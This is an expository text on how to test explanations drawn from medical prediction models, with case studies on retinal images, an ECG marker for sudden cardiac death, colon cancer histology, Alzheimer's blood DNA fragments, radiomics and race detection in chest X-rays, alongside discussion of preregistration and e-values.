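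The same group later looked for sex differences in the eyes of people with diabetes, in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men. The team proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that women might be at higher risk of swelling in the macula and men at higher risk of the form of the disease in which new vessels grow. The team could not have tested the part about new vessels with these images, because it had matched the men and women for severity. A registered follow-up would name the patients, the period, the diagnosis to count and the smallest difference in risk that matters.

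Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, noted that AI research venues did not require preregistration and argued that they should. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposed a preregistration template for experiments in which language models replace human participants. To show the need for one, Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative, depending on the combination.

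In the template, researchers specify the exact model version, settings and prompts, the main outcome, the test, and the rules for excluding responses. They must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. They may change the design midway if they state the rule beforehand, for example that they will switch to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%. If they plan to check several models or prompts, they must list them all and report every result. Most of this also applies to explaining a predictor, where retraining a network or drawing another set of maps likewise takes little effort. The pilot history would include every network, explanation tool and batch of images that someone looked at.

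Vaccaro answers several objections to registration. Horton and colleagues had written that the benefit of registering an experiment is hard to see when it costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro thinks registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap and quick, because researchers can easily keep trying variants until one works. Vaccaro adds that registration need not favour significance tests, since researchers can also register an estimate or a measure of predictive accuracy. They can still report chance discoveries if they label them as exploratory. If any single design seems arbitrary, they can register a range of designs and a rule for combining the results. Sharing code does not make registration redundant, because it lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't reveal earlier ones.

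The remaining objection is that people can explore first and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro's answer is the pilot history, which a dishonest researcher can falsify at some risk. This seems the weakest of the six answers for explanations of predictors, because a team with a trained network and a folder of photographs could run the confirmation test in an afternoon before registering it. Registering before the patients have been photographed, or having another hospital hold the data, would be safer.

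### When the theory is weak

Preregistration appears to help somewhat, but less than its supporters hoped. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz reviews mixed evidence, including a finding that about half of preregistered psychology experiments did not report all their planned hypotheses. He also describes "pre-hacking", in which researchers register the methods they expect to give a novel result. The literature then fills with conflicting findings even though each study follows its plan.

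Other critics object that registering a test does not make the theory behind it less vague. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* argues that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory. If that link is weak, better statistics do little to improve it. A post on Gelman's blog, *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), gives the example of a preregistered study that found the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They immediately proposed an opposite theory to explain the result.

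In the retinal study, the theme "men have more prominent vessels" led to ten of the 14 predictions, and four of those ten were confirmed. Delavari and colleagues concluded that the results confirm the theme. But the most direct measure of prominence, the share of the whole retina that vessels cover, was the same in both sexes. Men's vessels were also about 2% longer in total, so with the same coverage they must have been slightly thinner on average, although the altered photographs had suggested thicker ones. Registering the ten predictions would not have settled whether four successes count for or against the theme unless the team had also said which failed predictions would refute it.

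Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* argues that, in practice, work on either theory development or preregistration takes effort away from the other. A 2025 SIPS conference talk, *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies*, replied that few people have the skill or time to judge whether a theory is strong and makes clear predictions, and that preregistration can help with this. The reply fits explanations of superhuman predictors well, because someone who has to define a term like "prominent" before measuring anything will soon notice that it could mean several things.

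Rubin (2024) makes a more fundamental objection in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*. Popper measured the severity of a test by dividing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. Suppose a darker ring in men has an 80% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance given background knowledge alone. The ratio is 8, whether the researcher named the ring in advance or picked it from fourteen features afterwards. Popper relied on other scientists to expose a biased choice. In Mayo's account, severity does depend on how the feature was selected, and Rubin accepts that preregistration can help there, but only if researchers follow the plan exactly. If they may change it when the data seem to call for it, their analysis again depends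 on the data and the error rate is unknown.

Popper's solution works only if critics can test the claim themselves. The Vancouver team published its measurements, but privacy rules prevent it from publishing the hospital photographs, so outsiders can't measure other features in them. In such cases, a dated plan gives critics information they could not get otherwise. Rubin's point about deviations is harder to dismiss, but researchers can reduce the problem by stating the rules for changes in advance, as in Vaccaro's template, and by reporting the original analysis alongside any altered one.

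### Testing until there is enough evidence

A fixed confirmation set is inconvenient when new patients keep arriving. Testing each new batch at the 5% level until one succeeds would raise the risk of a false positive, just as testing several features does. E-values let researchers keep testing new batches without raising that risk. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) is true. It resembles the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that give no profit on average if that hypothesis is true.

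Researchers multiply the e-values from successive tests, like a gambler who stakes all the winnings on the next bet. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At the 5% level, they can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20. A p-value can be converted with the formula

e = κ × p<sup>κ − 1</sup>

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 / √p. Suppose three batches of patients give p-values of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The e-values are 2.5, 3.5 and 5, and their product is 8.8 after two batches and 44 after three, so the team can stop there. The price is that a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20.

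*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system of language-model agents that chooses its tests before looking at the data. One agent proposes a test, a checker scores its relevance to the hypothesis, and another agent runs it. The first agent sees only the names and descriptions of the data tables, which keeps it from choosing a test because the data look favourable.

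In one example, the hypothesis was that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The significance level was 10%, so the product of the e-values had to reach 10. The first test, of protein interactions, gave a p-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second, of gene activity across tissues, gave a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare gene variants, gave a p-value of 0.00047, and the product was then 30.8. That figure fits the formula if the third test counted as an e-value of 0.5.

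Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses. Its false-positive rates were 8% to 10%, and it detected 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. When they instead combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which assumes independent tests and a fixed stopping point, the false-positive rates were 17% to 31%. Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well as POPPER on one of the sets but took almost ten times as long.

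The guarantee depends on how well the agents perform. Without the relevance checker, the false-positive rates were 13% to 34%. The rate on one set was 78% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the main tests. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure. Huang and colleagues created their false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data, which removes every real association, so the error rates don't show how often a confounder would cause a false positive.

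Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the proposed hypothesis. Success rules out "no relationship" but leaves rival explanations that also predict a relationship. Each test must also check something the null hypothesis implies. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a retinal network does not use the vessel angle. This does not imply that the angle is the same in men and women, so even overwhelming evidence of a sex difference in the angle would not count against this null hypothesis.

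## Testing the explanation on new people and places

The network that Poplin and colleagues trained predicted sex equally well in British volunteers and American clinic patients. That was good evidence for the predictor, but it didn't test the explanation based on vessel angle, because nobody had measured the angle in either group. To test an explanation on new people, researchers have to measure the feature it names without using the model, and see how well that feature alone predicts the outcome.

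A predictor can work at a new hospital even when its explanation fails there, and vice versa. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 both at the hospital where researchers built it and at a distant one, while the AUC of the named feature falls from 0.65 to 0.50. Something other than that feature must be keeping the model accurate at the distant hospital. If the distant hospital used a different camera, the model might instead fail there, even though a person with a protractor would find the same difference in angles as before.

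Held-out patients from the same hospital can expose overfitting, but they share the hospital's equipment, referral habits and way of recording outcomes with the training patients. An independent cohort comes from another place, time or recruitment route, so it can also expose reliance on these local conditions.

### A model for sudden cardiac death

Many people who die suddenly of heart disease have an abnormal heart rhythm, or arrhythmia, that an implanted defibrillator could have stopped. Doctors decide who gets a defibrillator mainly by using ultrasound to measure the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves it with each beat. Selecting patients this way misses many of the people who die.

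Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*, tried to identify these people from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. They linked more than 440,000 ECGs from one Swedish region to death certificates. According to Scientific American, cardiologists had studied ECGs for decades without finding a pattern that reliably indicated a high risk of cardiac arrest. The team's score combines a network that predicts sudden death with others that predict LVEF and compare causes of death.

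Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) summarizes the main results of the *Nature* article. The model put 2.2% of the Swedish sample in its high-risk group, and 7.0% of that group died suddenly within a year. Reduced LVEF picked out 1.9% of the sample, of whom 4.6% died suddenly.

Only 13.9% of the model's high-risk group had a known reduced LVEF. Many of the other 86.1% had probably never had an ultrasound, so we can't conclude that ultrasound missed them. In the version of the study that went to referees, 77.5% of the sample had no recorded LVEF. A fairer comparison uses patients whose LVEF doctors had measured and found normal. Among them, the model still identified a group with a 6.4% yearly rate of sudden death.

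### Opening the lockbox

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the team's replies, which show how the lockbox worked. The team divided the Swedish data at random, keeping all of a patient's ECGs together. It trained the model on 30% and produced every result in the submitted paper from another 30%. The remaining 40% was the lockbox, which nobody on the team had opened when the paper was submitted.

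In the letter with the revised paper, Obermeyer told the editor that the team would retrain the model exactly as before on the 60% of the data it had already used, freeze it immediately, and reproduce the main results on the other 40%. He said he would understand if the outcome changed the editor's mind. The letter committed the team to this procedure before anyone knew the result, though it was not a formal preregistration.

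The lockbox analysis covered 119,541 ECGs from 35,885 patients under 80. The AUC was 0.872, up from 0.837 in the version the referees read, and the yearly death rate in the high-risk group was 7.0%, up from 6.1%. If the earlier results had come from overfitting, the new ones should have been worse. Doubling the training data probably explains some of the improvement.

All of these patients came from the same region and period as those in the training data. If Swedish doctors tended to write "sudden cardiac death" on the certificates of one kind of patient, the model could have learned that habit, and testing it on the lockbox data would not have revealed this.

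### Three countries and three outcomes

The team therefore tested the model in two other countries, where the outcomes were also different.

| Data | Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, lockbox | Sudden cardiac death on the death certificate | 0.872 |
| United States, one health system | Recorded ventricular fibrillation or tachycardia, the arrhythmias that can cause sudden death | 0.822 |
| Taiwan, one hospital's registry | Cardiac arrest from an arrhythmia, established by reviewing each case | 0.767 |

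In the American data, 29.1% of the ECGs in the riskiest 2.2% were followed by one of these arrhythmias within a year, compared with 3.8% of all ECGs. The Taiwanese result is based on only 96 ECGs from before a cardiac arrest and 4,011 controls.

One referee called these validations "forced" and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them, because the populations and outcomes differed so much from the Swedish ones. Obermeyer and colleagues replied that no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect. Some cardiologists who had heard them present the work distrusted death certificates and were reassured by the case reviews, while defibrillator specialists cared more about arrhythmias that a device can treat.

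The reply is convincing given that the model succeeded, because a quirk of Swedish death certificates can't explain why it predicts arrhythmias in American records. But a failure would have been harder to interpret. If the American AUC had been 0.65, the team could have blamed the change of outcome.

The referee also asked why, in the submitted version, the model predicted these arrhythmias better in the United States (0.792) than in Sweden (0.743). The team's first reason was that risk varied far more among the American patients, which makes them easier to rank. The standard deviation of predicted risk was 0.041 in the United States and 0.009 in Sweden. The second was that American hospitals earn more when they document these arrhythmias, so their records may be more complete. The team tried to check this by counting how often Swedish patients had worn heart monitors, but found only a handful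 of records, so the second reason remains a guess.

The ranking carried over to the United States better than the cut-off did. The revised paper used the same cut-off everywhere, a predicted risk of about 4%, which flagged 1.8% of the Swedish ECGs and 22.6% of the American ones.

### An outcome the model should not predict

A rival explanation is that the model recognises frail people, who are more likely to die of anything. To test this, the team used a placebo outcome, cardiac arrests that case reviews had attributed to causes other than arrhythmia. The model should predict these badly if it detects arrhythmia, but about as well as arrests from arrhythmia if it detects frailty.

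In the submitted version, the AUC was 0.769 for arrests from arrhythmias and 0.585 for arrests from other causes. This is a good test because both comparisons used the same people as controls. A general failure on Taiwanese ECGs can't explain the low figure, because the model worked for arrhythmias.

The team wrote that the model's result on the placebo outcome, 0.585, "approaches random guessing", but its 95% confidence interval, 0.545 to 0.662, excludes 0.5. The model beat chance by about a third as much on the placebo outcome as on the real one (0.085 against 0.269), so it seems to pick up some general risk too. The team had built the score partly from a comparison of causes of death, so the placebo result shows that a property they designed into the model also held in another country.

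Another referee noticed that in the Swedish data, recorded arrhythmias made up a smaller share of the combined total of recorded arrhythmias and sudden deaths among patients with higher scores. This might mean that the high-risk group included more deaths from other causes, which a defibrillator would not prevent. The team thought it more likely that these patients often died before anyone could record the arrhythmia. In a simulation, about 10% less testing in the riskiest tenth of patients was enough to produce the pattern. This shows that the team's explanation is possible, and the revised paper mentions both explanations.

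Some evidence suggests that defibrillators help this group. High-risk patients who already had one were 54.4% less likely to die suddenly than expected. Doctors had chosen who received the devices, so the devices may not have caused the difference. But the team also applied the same method to patients with reduced LVEF and got a figure close to the one from randomised trials.

All these results concern the score. None of them depends on what in the ECG produces it.

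### A slurred wave

The team morphed low-risk ECGs into high-risk ones. According to Schubert's code page for the study, they used a variational autoencoder, which compresses each ECG into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the trace from them. Small changes to the numbers produce a slightly different but still realistic trace.

Cardiologists already knew many of the features that changed as the predicted risk rose, but one was new to them. It appeared in aVL, one of the twelve leads, or electrical views of the heart, in a standard ECG. Each heartbeat produces a spike called the QRS complex, whose upward peak is the R wave. In the high-risk traces, the downstroke from this peak looked slurred.

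Patient Care Online describes the feature as slurring in the last part of the R wave, while one referee called it a missing S wave. Someone measuring the depth of the S wave could get a different result from someone measuring the steepness of the downstroke.

The team settled on two measurements of the QRS complex. The "first difference" is how much the voltage changes from one sample to the next, and the "second difference" is how much that change itself changes. Both are smaller when the wave is slurred. Anyone can calculate them from a digital ECG without the model.

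In the Swedish data that the referees saw, each measurement in aVL had an AUC of 0.58 for sudden death. The model's AUC was 0.837, so the explained share is about 24%. Among the 1.8% of ECGs ranked riskiest by the first difference, 1.4% preceded a sudden death within a year, compared with 0.5% of all ECGs and 6.1% of the model's high-risk group. The team said it values these measurements as a source of hypotheses about the heart, and that they capture only part of what the morphs show.

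### Does the slur add to what cardiologists knew?

A referee suspected the slur might be a sign of left axis deviation, which cardiologists already measure. In left axis deviation, the heart's overall electrical direction is further left than usual. This often results from a block in one branch of the heart's wiring, and it changes the shape of the wave in aVL.

The team put the slur and the axis into the same regression, along with heart rate and the standard ECG intervals. Each standard deviation decrease in the first difference in aVL was associated with a 0.10 percentage point higher risk of sudden death within a year. For the axis, the figure was 0.08 points per standard deviation. The average risk was 0.52%, so the effects are small in absolute terms but not trivial. The second difference in aVL was not a significant predictor of sudden death, but it was a significant predictor of recorded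 arrhythmias.

The evidence is probably weaker than it looks, because most patients contributed several ECGs. According to a table in the replies, 538 ECGs came from only 112 people who died suddenly. The standard error for the first difference, 0.025 points, is about what one would get by treating all the ECGs as independent. If accounting for repeated ECGs of the same people doubled the standard error, the effect would be barely significant.

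The team also considered other known signs. In some heart patients, the spike takes longer to reach its peak, but this delay was no greater in the high-risk traces. Scars from earlier heart attacks can put notches in the QRS complex, which would make the differences larger, but the differences were smaller in high-risk traces. A longer QRS complex also predicts sudden death, but the regression already accounted for its length.

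### Would another starting trace have shown something else?

The other referee found the concentration in a single lead "striking and almost startling". The referee asked whether the team had repeated the experiment and seen aVL change each time, because a generative model may reveal different features depending on the starting trace.

The team replied that it had done several runs and that the changes in aVL were consistently the most visible. It did not say how many starting traces it had used, or whether it had asked people unaware of the finding to describe them, as Ludwig and Mullainathan had done with their morphed faces. Instead, it measured the slur in all twelve leads and trained a separate model on each lead. The table shows the AUCs for five of these models.

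| Lead | Slur, first difference | Slur, second difference | Model trained on this lead alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| aVL | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| III | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| V5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| V6 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| V3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that this challenged their prior belief. The slur was easiest to see in aVL, but it predicted sudden death about as well in most other leads. In the regressions that accounted for axis, the first difference in aVL had the eighth-largest effect of the twelve leads. A cardiologist who learned to look for the slur only in aVL would not necessarily be checking the most informative lead.

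The result for lead V3 limits the explanation further. A model given only this lead had an AUC of 0.82, but the slur there predicted almost nothing, so the model must have relied mostly on something else.

The team suggested that the signal is spread across the leads because some process affects the whole heart muscle. This may be right, but a local problem could also show up in many leads. ECG machines calculate six of the twelve leads from two independent voltages; aVL, for example, is half the difference between leads I and III. The chest leads, V1 to V6, have their own electrodes, but each also picks up activity from the whole heart.

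The new analysis is useful because it shows that the slur isn't peculiar to aVL. But it doesn't fully answer the referee, because the team might have noticed and named a different feature if they had started with different traces.

### The evidence for each claim about the slur

The model claim, that the score depends on the slur, has moderate support. The morphs raised the score, but they changed the axis as well as the slur, so the slur may have contributed little. Outsiders need the model to test this claim, but at the time of the review, the team had not released the weights because it was unsure how European privacy law would apply.

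The claim that people with a more slurred wave are more likely to die suddenly has better support, at least in Sweden. The effect is modest, but it remained after the team accounted for several known signs. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, reports that the published study also describes the slurred wave as an independent predictor.

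Every test of the slur in the published replies used Swedish ECGs. The American and Taiwanese figures quoted in news reports are for the model's score, so they don't replicate the finding about the slur. Testing the slur outside Sweden would take little work because the Taiwanese data are open to researchers, and the team suggested that others replicate this part of the study. With 96 ECGs recorded before a cardiac arrest, each from a different person, a one-sided test would detect an AUC of 0.58 about 85% of the time.

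The proposed mechanism is that diffuse fibrosis, or scarring, slows and breaks up the electrical signal as it crosses the heart muscle. Magnetic resonance imaging of some high-risk patients showed subtle scarring of this kind. But doctors order such scans for people they are already worried about, many of whom may have scars whatever their ECGs look like. A better test would take people referred for the same reasons and compare the scans of those with and without the slur. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the link is preliminary and that no biopsies have confirmed it. After a referee asked the team to label the idea speculative, they revised the paper to call it very speculative.

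Changxin Lai, who reviewed the study and wrote the commentary in *Nature*, said that this kind of work can "move beyond prediction, towards scientific discovery". That description is premature for the fibrosis but reasonable for the association, though the association still needs to be tested in another country.

### Tumour cells next to fat

A feature from a colon cancer model has been through more of these tests. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a model on microscope slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria, to predict who would die of the disease. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.698 in 1,239 held-out patients from the same period and 0.686 in 738 later patients.

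Known clinical features, such as the tumour's depth and its spread to lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's scores. To find what explained the rest, the team had another network sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance. The amounts of each group on a patient's slides together explained 73% to 80% of the variation, and ten of the groups explained about 60%. One of those ten consisted partly of out-of-focus patches, so researchers have to look at each group before concluding that it reflects biology.

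The kind of patch most strongly associated with a high score contained small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to a lot of fat. The team called it the tumour-adipose feature. Software measured how much of it each patient had, and this amount alone predicted survival almost as well as the whole model.

| Patients | Model AUC | Feature AUC | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same period as training (1,239) | 0.698 | 0.661 | 81% |
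| Later period (738) | 0.686 | 0.682 | 98% |

These shares are far higher than the 24% for the slur, partly because the model was much weaker than the ECG model. They held up in later patients, though all the patients came from the same institute. Ten kinds of patch explained only about 60% of the variation in the model's scores, so the scores clearly depended on more than fat. Much of the remaining variation may have added little to the model's predictions of survival.

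Up to this point, a computer had measured the feature. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) had two pathologists learn to recognise it and score it on archived slides from an independent data set. Their scores were reproducible and separated patients with different chances of survival. This tests the explanation directly, because the pathologists could score the slides without the model.

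Pathologists had meanwhile found nearly the same feature without a model. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* describes SARIFA, a marker that its authors first reported in the same year as the tumour-adipose feature. A colorectal tumour has this marker if at least five tumour cells directly touch fat cells, with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. The paper calls the two features very similar but not identical. The pathologists defined SARIFA from what they saw under the microscope, so their finding can't be an artefact of one network or of how someone grouped its patches.

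Other models have produced similar results. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* examined more than 4,000 patients in four international cohorts and found that direct contact between tumour and fat was more common among patients a deep-learning model rated as high-risk.

Tumour depth alone is unlikely to account for all of these findings, although it is an obvious rival explanation. Fat lies outside the muscular wall of the bowel, so a tumour that touches it may simply have grown further. But the model of Wulczyn and colleagues performed about as well when they looked only at tumours in one category of depth. Another group had linked inflamed fat to lymph node spread in shallow tumours, and *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* later found a related feature, inflamed fat with occasional tumour cells, in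 deeper ones.

The association between tumour contact with fat and poor survival is now well supported, but every study in the meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* was retrospective. Nobody had scored the feature in new patients and then followed their outcomes. The mechanism is less certain. L'Imperio and colleagues wrote that more work was needed on the biological significance of the tumour-adipose feature and on a scoring method that pathologists elsewhere could reproduce.

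### DNA fragments in Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) shows that a test on new people can establish little when it includes only a few of them. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, worked with Prima Mente, whose model Pleiades analyses the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. A classifier built on Pleiades learned to recognise Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had it.

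Researchers at the two companies expected the classifier to rely on methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. They broke the activity of Pleiades down into features and traced the diagnosis mostly to nine of them, all strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments.

The researchers then tested the explanation in the right way, without using Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90% of the samples. Finally, they applied a simple regression on those 11 to an independent cohort, which differed from the first group in age, in how doctors had diagnosed the disease and possibly in how laboratories had handled the blood.

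| Features in the simple model | AUC in the independent cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated share of DNA from each cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

That cohort contained 25 people. The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to almost perfect. It also overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so the claim that fragment length generalises better is plausible but not established. The report also omits the full Pleiades classifier's AUC in these 25 people, which is needed to calculate the explained share.

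The companies also tested their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, as a placebo outcome. They took the AUC of 0.51 as evidence that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. This is weaker evidence than the Taiwanese comparison, where the model had succeeded and failed within the same registry. The Parkinson's samples came from a separate data set, so the classifier might have failed on Alzheimer's patients there too. Adding samples from Alzheimer's patients to that data set would show whether it does.

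Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the samples. For instance, blood that stands too long before processing picks up long pieces of DNA from bursting white cells. Ranking the regions within each person gives some protection, because a shift that affects all regions equally would leave the ranks unchanged, though one that affects some regions more than others could still change them.

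The finding may also be less novel than the title suggests. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, describes an earlier study that compared blood plasma from people with and without Alzheimer's disease and found notable differences in fragmentation. The earlier result weakens the claim to a discovery but makes the association more believable, because it did not come from Pleiades.

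According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, experimental validation is under way. If the true AUC is near 0.78, narrowing its confidence interval to about 0.05 on either side would take roughly 330 people, half of them with the disease.

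## Changing the feature to see what follows

Researchers can credit an association to the wrong feature even if it holds in every cohort. If two features occur together in Sweden, Taiwan and the United States, tests in all three countries will confirm whichever one the researchers named. To find out which feature accounts for the association, they have to change one and leave the other alone. They can change it in the model's input, in its training data, or in the world, and each kind of change tests a different claim.

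### Three kinds of intervention

Editing the input tests the model claim, which is that the output depends on the feature. Researchers take real photographs, narrow the vessel angle by a set amount, run the trained network on both versions and average the change in the score. As a control, they make an equally large edit that leaves the angle unchanged, such as shifting the same vessels sideways. They should also widen the angle in some photographs, because a network that is only reacting to tampering may respond the same way to narrowing and widening. The result applies only to the network, and the typical error is to read it as a fact about eyes.

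Removing the feature and retraining tests whether a network can learn to make the prediction without it. Researchers erase the feature from every image, train a new network on the erased images and compare its AUC with that of a network trained on the originals. As a control, they train a third network on images from which they have erased something equally large but supposedly irrelevant. They should train each version several times from different random weights to see how much the AUC varies from that alone. They also need to check the erasure by training a network to recover the feature from the erased images. The typical error is to conclude from an unchanged AUC that the original network did not use the feature.

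The two vessel angles, which have a correlation of 0.99, show why that is wrong. Suppose a network uses only the artery angle, which has an AUC of 0.62, and the vein angle differs between the sexes only because veins follow arteries. Editing the arteries changes the network's score, but editing the veins does not. If researchers erase the arteries and retrain, however, the new network will use the veins and reach an AUC of about 0.619, nearly matching the first network even though that one depended entirely on the arteries.

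Changing the feature in the world tests the mechanism claim. Researchers alter the feature in a randomly chosen half of the cases, leave the other half alone or give it a sham treatment, and compare the outcomes, all without needing the model. The typical error is to credit the feature with an effect that came from something else the treatment changed. A drug that widens blood vessels also lowers blood pressure, so fewer strokes among the people who took it would not show that vessel width matters.

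### A texture signature that measured size

In 2014, Aerts, Velazquez and colleagues published a formula that predicted how long patients with lung cancer would live. It came from radiomics, in which researchers calculate hundreds of numbers from the outlined tumour on a scan and look for those that predict an outcome. The team started with 440 numbers and kept four: one for brightness, one for shape, one for texture, and the same texture measure recalculated after filtering the scan. Readers took the formula to measure how uneven the tumour's tissue was.

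It did well in new patients. Its C-index, the counterpart of AUC for survival times, was between 0.65 and 0.69 in three external groups, two of which had head and neck cancer instead of lung cancer. Later studies, two of which included members of the original team, validated it in three more groups. Putz and Fietkau (2021), in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, a German commentary on the case, note that people saw this consistency across scanners and cohorts as a sign that radiomics could move from research into clinical use.

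Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, tested the texture explanation by randomly shuffling the brightness values of the voxels, the small blocks that make up a computed tomography (CT) scan. This destroyed the texture but kept each tumour's outline, and therefore its volume. Features calculated from the shuffled scans should have predicted survival worse if the prediction depended on texture, and about as well if it depended on volume.

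| Head and neck cancer, 527 patients | C-index |
|---|---|
| Signature, original scans | 0.64 |
| Signature, shuffled scans | 0.64 |
| Tumour volume alone | 0.64 |

This result follows from the formulas. The brightness feature, called energy, adds up the squared brightness of every voxel in the tumour. Four voxels with brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4 have an energy of 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, however they are arranged. A tumour with two voxels of each brightness has an energy of 60, because it is twice as large.

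The texture feature, grey-level nonuniformity, sounds less dependent on size. It counts runs, which are rows of neighbouring voxels with the same brightness:

nonuniformity = (the sum, over all grey levels, of the squared number of runs at that level) / (the total number of runs)

If there are N runs and each grey level has a fixed share *p* of them, each level contributes (pN)² / N, or p²N, so the sum is proportional to N. A tumour twice as large with the same texture has about twice the nonuniformity. The feature's correlations with volume were 0.97 and 0.99 in the two groups of patients that Welch and colleagues analysed.

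Three of the four features were strongly correlated with tumour volume, and Putz and Fietkau explain that the selection method probably favoured such features. Aerts and colleagues had kept the features that were most stable between repeated scans and outlines and that best predicted survival. Tumour volume has both properties, so features that indirectly measured it ranked highest.

Shuffling could separate the two explanations because they implied different results. The six external groups could not separate them, because large tumours are dangerous in every hospital. The equal C-indices alone would not have been enough, since a model fitted to shuffled scans might have used volume to make up for the lost texture. But the features correlated with volume in the original scans too, and they lost predictive power when Welch and colleagues corrected them for volume.

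The signature seems to have measured more than volume. Its shape feature was only weakly correlated with volume (−0.38) and predicted survival independently of it. In 2014, Aerts and colleagues found that adding the signature to volume raised the C-index from 0.63 to 0.65 in one group, from 0.68 to 0.69 in another and from 0.65 to 0.68 in a third. By the formula for the explained share, volume alone achieves 83% to 95% of the combined model's above-chance performance. Welch and colleagues also used different software and a different set of head and neck patients, so their analysis does not exactly repeat the original.

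### How networks recognise race in chest X-rays

The lung signature had two clear rivals. Many more explanations have been considered for how networks predict race from chest X-rays, and none has been found to account for most of their accuracy. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out patients and 0.96 to 0.98 at other hospitals. Radiologists generally consider the task impossible. Race is a social category, so the networks must be detecting differences in patients' bodies, their health or the way staff took and processed the images.

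The team tested many explanations. In some tests they predicted race from the suspected cue alone. In others they altered the images, then either trained a new network on them or ran the existing one.

| Suspected cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Cue alone | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases | Cue alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Cues alone | 0.64–0.65 |
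| Bone density | Clip the brightest pixels and retrain | 0.945 and 0.960 |
| Areas marked on saliency maps | Cover them, same network | 0.67 or higher |
| Detail lost by blurring | Blur the images, same network | 0.64–0.72 |

Disease seems unnecessary, because the AUC for Black patients was still 0.949 on X-rays with no abnormal finding. But the article's summary of experiments also lists a model trained on data with equal disease distribution, which reached an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing a data set usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain the drop, but disease may also contribute more than the other tests suggest. The combined cues are also not negligible, since their AUC of 0.65 is an explained share of about 31% for a network with an AUC of 0.99, although the network may not use them.

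In the 2021 preprint of the same study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues), the team divided each X-ray into nine equal patches. With the top middle patch blacked out, a retrained network distinguished White patients from others with an AUC of 0.90. A network trained on that patch alone reached 0.88. The patch is therefore nearly sufficient for the prediction but almost entirely dispensable, because the cue is available in many places. When a prediction is overdetermined like this, removing one feature at a time cannot show that the original network did not use it, so researchers would have to remove several together.

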